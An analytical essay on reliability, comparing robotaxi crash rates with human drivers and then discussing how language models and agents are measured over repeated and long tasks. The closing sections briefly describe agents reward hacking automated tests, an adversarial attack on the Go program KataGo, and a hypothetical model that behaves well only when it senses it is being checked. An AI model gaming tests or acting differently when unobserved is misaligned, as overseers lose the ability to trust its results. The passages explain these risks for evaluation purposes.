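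Driverless Future, a blog, objected in 2016 that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. There are about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so counting crashes would raise RAND's 275 million miles to roughly 300 million. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.20 by 2024.

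### How researchers build a human crash rate

Comparing injuries requires fewer miles of driving, but people and robotaxi companies report different kinds of crashes. American drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't even then. Until 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required robotaxi companies to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Waymo says that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of each vehicle involved by less than 1 mile per hour.

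Researchers therefore compare only crashes above a certain severity, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag. Minor injuries still go unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where it may be a little too low.

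The human crash rate also depends on which roads are counted. Waymo's human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense streets have more crashes. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

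It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would seem to crash almost 80% more often.

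Insurance claims are a second source, and include crashes that the police never recorded. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

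### Injuries in Waymo's data

Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026 and count every crash its driverless cars were in, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes | Waymo | Average drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
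| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

The ranges are too narrow because they include chance variation in Waymo's numbers but not uncertainty in the human ones. Nobody knows precisely how many injuries people fail to report. That uncertainty could shift the 82% difference by several points, but most of the difference would remain.

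Waymo's serious injury figure is less certain. The company counts a crash only once it has a police report confirming the severity, so some may be missing. Two more serious injury crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. Over the first 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and no type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

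The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed, from 80% at 7.1 million miles to 82% at 271.3 million. This looks like a plateau, although the cities, the software and the benchmark all changed over that period. Other drivers may be the main reason. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two counts are equal by definition.

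If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, another vehicle ran into Waymo's car in about 79 of them. Average drivers would have had 169 such crashes and been in the car in front in about half of them, or 85. Waymo's cars would then be hit from behind about as often as average drivers' cars, and nearly all of the 48% reduction would come from Waymo rarely hitting the car ahead. Even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light, so a robotaxi's crash rate will stay above zero as long as people drive most of the other cars.

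Jang considers whether abrupt braking might cause some of these collisions. The driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stopped when they were rear-ended, and Jang sees no sign of bias in that comparison. But a car can brake too sharply without stopping, so this doesn't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, then kept the 22% of the remaining 736 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving.

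TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were reduced by 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it relies on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. Jang had a language model apply a written rule to the same kinds of reports, and it classed 27% as possibly or definitely reportable. If the same share applied to Waymo's crashes, the reduction would be about 61%. But many human drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, which makes the human rate too low.

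The two analyses disagree about individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo's data show 90% fewer injury crashes, the largest reduction in its five areas. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, based on few miles, while Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The analyses cover different periods and crash severities and build their benchmarks differently, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. I trust the overall result more than any single city's.

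### Deaths

At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. That distance is slightly shorter than the one in the RAND calculation, which also requires a record without deaths. In at least two fatal crashes in 2025, another vehicle ran into a Waymo car. Waymo's cars did not start either crash, but both count under a benchmark that ignores fault. With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the national average.

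The national average is a poor comparison because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries. It had three crashes in that category, against 58 expected. Its cars are therefore unlikely to kill more people than average drivers do, since an unusually large share of their serious crashes would have to be fatal.

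Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful but not independent, because Waymo wrote both the software and the simulation.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Jang compared crashes above a fixed severity and found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

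Empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in crashes, though. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo had 82% fewer airbag crashes than average drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, while average drivers would have had 54 over the same distance.

Empty miles matter more when measuring safety per journey. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it has twice as many injury crashes per mile with a passenger as per mile overall, and its reduction relative to the human rate drops from 82% to about 64%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxis also drive without passengers.

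### Other operators, recalls and investigations

Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo. IIHS also judged 50 crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Amazon's Zoox and 10 involving other companies to be reportable, but it could not calculate crash rates because none of these companies published their driverless mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a crash count depends on both how well a system drives and how much it drives. For example, Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

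Jang's method compares only types of crash, so it needs no mileage data. When Jang left out the dominant operator, driverless cars still seldom ran into the vehicle in front, but the range was wide (0 to 45 times for every 100 times they were hit). The comparison doesn't measure how often the remaining companies' cars crash.

Tesla's evidence is weaker still. Most of its cars have Level 2 automation, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports for such systems, but attributes this to the size of its fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's own figures for miles between crashes look very good, but they measure the software and the supervising driver together. When a driver takes over just in time, the crash that the software would have had isn't counted, so the figures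 don't show how the car would do alone. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

NHTSA has found problems that crash rates did not reveal. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. In October 2025 the agency began investigating almost 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

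Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases. No child was hurt, so the injury statistics were unaffected, but every car had the same fault.

The worst known failure of a robotaxi happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Most human drivers would have known she was there. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later.

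### The average driver, the attentive driver and the careful one

All these comparisons use the average for all drivers, including people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A robotaxi that only matched this average would be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo uses a stricter standard in simulations, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. The crash rate for such drivers is unknown, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. As a rough guess, if those 41% of fatal crashes would not happen without alcohol, and drunk drivers cover few miles, the sober death rate would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the 275 million miles would become 466 million.

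Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 64% lower than that of drivers who had half as many injury crashes as average. To match Waymo, drivers would need a rate less than one-fifth of the average.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, and at making the roads safer through their use. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on careless driving, where courts use it to judge how somebody drove on one occasion. Because it is a standard of behaviour, it isn't obvious what crash rate corresponds to it. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

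UN Regulation 157, which has applied since 2021 to cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves, puts numbers on a similar idea. It includes a model of how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 19 metres before it begins to slow. If this driver could avoid the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. A laboratory can check that in a day, without driving millions of miles, but only for situations specified in advance. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which adds audits of the manufacturer, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are in use.

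The United States has no comparable federal standard. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA can order recalls when it finds a defect, and states such as California decide who gets a permit. In July 2026 IIHS called the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

Whether a self-driving car did better than a human would have in a crash can depend on which human driver it is compared with. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. According to The Verge Today, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to about 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. But the model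 covers only how the driver responds after the hazard appears. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school, and could have missed the child.

### When to deploy

Advocates of deploying automated cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver argue that waiting would lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer than average, they would save about 390 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer would save about 3,500, but if those arrive on the same date either way, deploying the early cars saves additional lives in the meantime.

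That last condition matters most. Early deployment might bring the better cars sooner, because developers learn from real traffic, but it might also delay them if a shocking crash turns the public or regulators against the technology. In this example, a one-year delay would cancel nine years of early benefit. Cruise lost its permits after a single crash while Waymo kept driving in the same city, so a backlash may stop one company rather than all of them.

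The effect on safety also depends on which drivers the cars replace. Even a mediocre system saves lives if it mostly replaces drunk drivers, but a system slightly better than average makes journeys more dangerous if it replaces careful ones. Pedestrians and cyclists are also at risk, and they never agreed to take part. Their risk could rise even if total crashes fall, so the figures by type of victim matter as much as the overall rate. Waymo's figures are reassuring, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

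New kinds of crash are harder to weigh, because a software fault may kill somebody who would have survived with a human driver, even while total deaths fall. A supporter of early deployment can reply that the people it saves are just as real, though nobody can name them. This reply is fair if total deaths are lower, but a fault shared by every car can raise them quickly, and a good record on ordinary streets is little evidence about that risk. Quartz (2026) reports a related concern among analysts, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

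Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot schemes, with rules that change as evidence comes in, and the numbers support this. Suppose a new system were ten times as deadly as the average driver. In a pilot of 5 million miles, it would cause on average about 0.5 more deaths than average drivers would. Over the same distance, average drivers would cause nearly four reported injuries and the new system perhaps dozens, so regulators could stop it before the fleet grew.

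## Reliability of language models and agents since 2022

In 2022 driverless cars still seemed stuck in testing, while language models were improving fast. Alyssa Vance offered an explanation in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers judged models by their average accuracy, but driving and surgery depend on how rarely somebody makes a disastrous mistake. Most tests suited tasks like reading digits, where 99.9% accuracy is practically perfect, but that is far too low for a machine that operates heavy equipment.

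### Ten nines for drivers

American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Vance guessed that they make 100 decisions per mile, which would mean that one decision in 10 billion kills somebody, a reliability of ten nines (99.99999999%). The best neural network figure in the post was 99.997%, for text generators at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Similar arithmetic suggested that, to match McDonald's staff, a chatbot could have an offensive outburst in no more than one of 2.5 billion conversations.

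Two of the ten nines come from the guess about decisions per mile, since the record per mile has only eight. Readers also objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions a second later. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and usually have time to fix it. If drivers err equally often, then at 30 miles per hour they make one error every three miles, or every 300 decisions, and get about 99.7% of decisions right. One error in 33 million then leads to a death. On these assumptions, the driver's decisions account for only two and a half of the ten nines. The other seven and a half come from everything that prevents an error from killing anyone, including the driver's own corrections.

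Some of those come from engineers. Readers pointed to the design of roads and cars, and one made the same point about surgery, which was much deadlier before better tools and procedures. The American traffic death rate per mile fell by over a third between 1994 and 2013, and it seems unlikely that drivers became that much more careful in 19 years.

These replies weaken the comparison between a driver's ten nines and a model's four or five, because the model's figure doesn't account for recovery from errors, but they don't weaken Vance's main argument. A machine that replaces a driver benefits from the roads and airbags, but it has to catch and correct its own mistakes, and a test that scores single answers doesn't measure that ability. Waymo's cars, which have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, show that a complete system can have it.

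### Asking more than once

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly might always fail on the same tenth of them, or it might fail on any question one time in ten. A user can learn to avoid the questions it gets wrong in the first case, but not in the second. Researchers have to ask each question several times to tell the two cases apart.

In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues did this with simulated customer service. An agent talks to a customer played by another language model, and has to follow the company's rules and leave its database in the right state. They introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for one task is:

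pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in five of six attempts has a success rate of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because most sets of four attempts include the failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would all have succeeded only 2% of the time, so it must have nearly always succeeded at some tasks.

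Measuring rare failures also requires an accurate answer key. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked questions from 15 popular tests and corrected or removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still got some elementary school word problems wrong. Such mistakes had been easy to dismiss as faults in the answer key.

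### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined clean questions with repeated attempts. The test has 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original question without tools, and they discarded another 115 families after checking for ambiguity and wrong answers.

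They ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried every question in a family four times:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
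| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Given their single-try scores, they would have got all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time if they had failed at random, at the same rate on every question. Their failures cluster on particular questions, most of all for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries at each question and the best one counts.

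About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on all 16 answers fell by 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only three points in vision. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak, were among people's best categories.

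The 86% score doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower share than the best models got on the whole test. Nobody asked the people the same question four times, but if a person's errors were spread evenly, that person would get all four versions of a question right only about 68% of the time. The majority answer of the four people would have been right on every question, but only because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of them got right. The researchers also chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, which lowers the models' scores.

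Consistency is still improving quickly. Claude Fable went from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and GPT Astra went from 83.4% to 92.4% between versions 6 and 6.2. But with only 136 families, the margin of error on the best score is about four points, which is too large to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.99%.

### Success over many steps

An agent that writes software or runs experiments has to get many things right in a row. The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be before the agent usually fails. It times skilled people on most of the tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may need far less time.

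Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a simple model of these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task it can do with a success rate of p is:

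T_p = h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

Under this pattern, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon. For 99% success, it is about a seventieth, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by ten. Ord suggested that this pattern would arise if a task consists of many steps, the agent has to get every one right, and it seldom recovers from a mistake.

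According to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If a model with a 27-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, its horizon would be 8.7 hours at 80% reliability, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%.

The 99% horizon would reach 27 hours after doubling about six times. That would take about 22 months at the current doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues put at 3.6 months. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on) would take another year. In 2025, Ord used a doubling time of seven months and estimated four years for 99% and two more for each further nine. Both calculations assume that the trend continues and that the failure rate is constant within a task.

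### Evidence against a constant rate

METR's 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than the constant rate predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. The gap was larger for GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's horizons for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the constant rate predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

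In 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a slightly more flexible curve fitted better:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is the old model. If κ is below 1, failures are concentrated at the start, so an agent does worse on short tasks than the old model predicts and better on very long ones. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the fitted values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the choice of κ matters more with every nine:

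| Success rate | κ = 1 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 68 seconds | 2 seconds |

Zhao shows that we still can't infer from such a curve whether agents fail less as they go along, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks, so its hourly failure rate seems to fall sharply. But the rate is constant within each task, and only seems to fall because nearly all the successes on tasks of ten hours or more come from the easier half.

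Repeated runs can reveal such a mixture. In this example, the agent would complete a ten-hour task twice in a row about 44% of the time, whereas independent runs with a 47% success rate would give only 22%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern in real data. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that repeated runs all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

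Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate the two effects, and nine of the ten leading models in the newer data appeared to fail more as a task went on. But none of them did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The analysis also assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task.

Zhao tested that assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple sums in which each step used the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Making a task longer can therefore make even its early steps harder, at least for these two models and this kind of puzzle. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*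 (2026) also found that the failure rate per step rises during long tasks, and that an agent's success can collapse within 16 steps when the agent directs its own work.

So we don't know whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task, and the 23 minutes is only a rough guide. METR itself doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate. There may also be no task length short enough for an agent to be 99% reliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks, as timed on people, hardly differ in difficulty for AI. An agent that isn't 99% reliable on half-hour tasks may therefore not be on two-minute ones either.

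Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. METR warned that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On that set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) found that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

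### Horizons in real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI published results from its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved running models.

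The gap is much larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's chart and another index of model ability. He found that OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Part of that ratio comes from the extrapolation, because 26.7 hours is three times what the constant rate gives for a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

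But 12 minutes is also short compared with OpenAI's own results on longer tasks. If agents finish 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant failure rate would give them an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. OpenAI's work probably includes short tasks that its agents nearly always fail and long ones that they nearly always finish. If so, a research manager might learn more from a list of the tasks agents fail than from any horizon.

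### Declining and voting

Users can reduce the errors they receive by accepting only some of a model's work. The simplest way is to let the model decline to answer. One reader of Vance's post thought that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on handwritten digits if they said "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Another asked how, since getting a network to recognise its own doubtful cases was still a research problem. The MNIST test set, with 10,000 digits, is too small to check the claim, because by the rule of three, showing seven nines takes 30 million accepted digits without an error.

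Current language models seldom decline to answer when they should. In the First Exam, only 4% of wrong responses contained no definite answer. Claude models at least expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell whether rejecting hedged answers would help.

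Voting can remove random errors. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. They treated each move as a separate question, gave the model only the current position and the last move, and asked repeatedly until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. They also threw out answers that were suspiciously long or badly formatted. The system made every move correctly.

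If each vote is right with probability p, independently, and there is only one wrong alternative, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets 0.2% of moves wrong, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about eight in a billion per move and raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99%. Because the error shrinks exponentially as the required lead grows, a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Starting a new prompt for each question also avoids the long prompts that caused trouble in Zhao's experiment.

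This works only if a job can be split into small steps in advance. For the puzzle, the model was told the strategy. The model must also be right more often than wrong at every step. If it consistently prefers the wrong move in one position out of 10,000, it will meet about 100 such positions, and the wrong move will win the vote each time. Zhao found something similar in a pilot study with the same puzzle, where one systematic error caused most of the failures. Voting would hardly help GPT-6.2 Astra on the First Exam either, since it nearly always fails the same questions.

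Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand, so an error in the answer key is an unlikely explanation. Across families that at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failures, compared with 43% expected by chance. Choosing questions that had already fooled some models may exaggerate the overlap, but Knight and Leveson's programmers had also made the same mistakes on the same inputs.

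### Outside checkers

A checker that works differently from the model avoids some of these shared errors. How much it helps depends on how often it passes wrong answers and how often the model is right. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hard problems, and a checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the model solves only 1% of the problems, about half the answers the same checker accepts will be wrong.

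Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, accepts almost no invalid proofs. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts, and the user can still trust a proof that Lean accepts. This is one reason AI systems can produce formally verified results in advanced mathematics, such as OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but still miscount coffee mugs. A person has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because Lean can't. No one can write a complete formal statement of a good diagnosis or a good research plan.

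The automatic tests used for software are much weaker. Before METR counts an agent's successes, it searches the runs by computer and by hand for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. An agent that can see what a test rewards may look for these hacks, so the test's past rate of passing ordinary bad work is no longer a good guide to how often it will pass the agent's bad work.

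### Failures that averages do not limit

An average error rate describes cases drawn from ordinary use. If an attacker chooses the cases, it matters only whether the system has a weakness the attacker can find. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, where programs had been far better than any person since the late 2010s.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then encircled the surrounding ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked against other programs. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15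 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the other replaced its network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. KataGo's results in millions of games against itself had not revealed the weakness. Go is also an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

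A model's own goals could cause failures that are just as hard to find by sampling. Suppose a model behaves well except when it sees a sign that nobody is checking. If that sign never appears in tests, we can't learn what the model does when it sees the sign, even from a million clean tests. The rule of three doesn't apply because the tests don't resemble real use. Rewarding good test results can't remove the problem either, since a model with such goals would have a reason to do well on tests.

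People also fail deliberately. One reader of Vance's post mentioned pilots who crash on purpose, and a reply cited a list of eight such crashes in roughly a billion commercial flights over 50 years. The reply compared these cases to misaligned AI rather than to AI error. But those pilots made their decisions separately, years apart. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a condition that causes one copy to act against its users could affect all of them on the same day.
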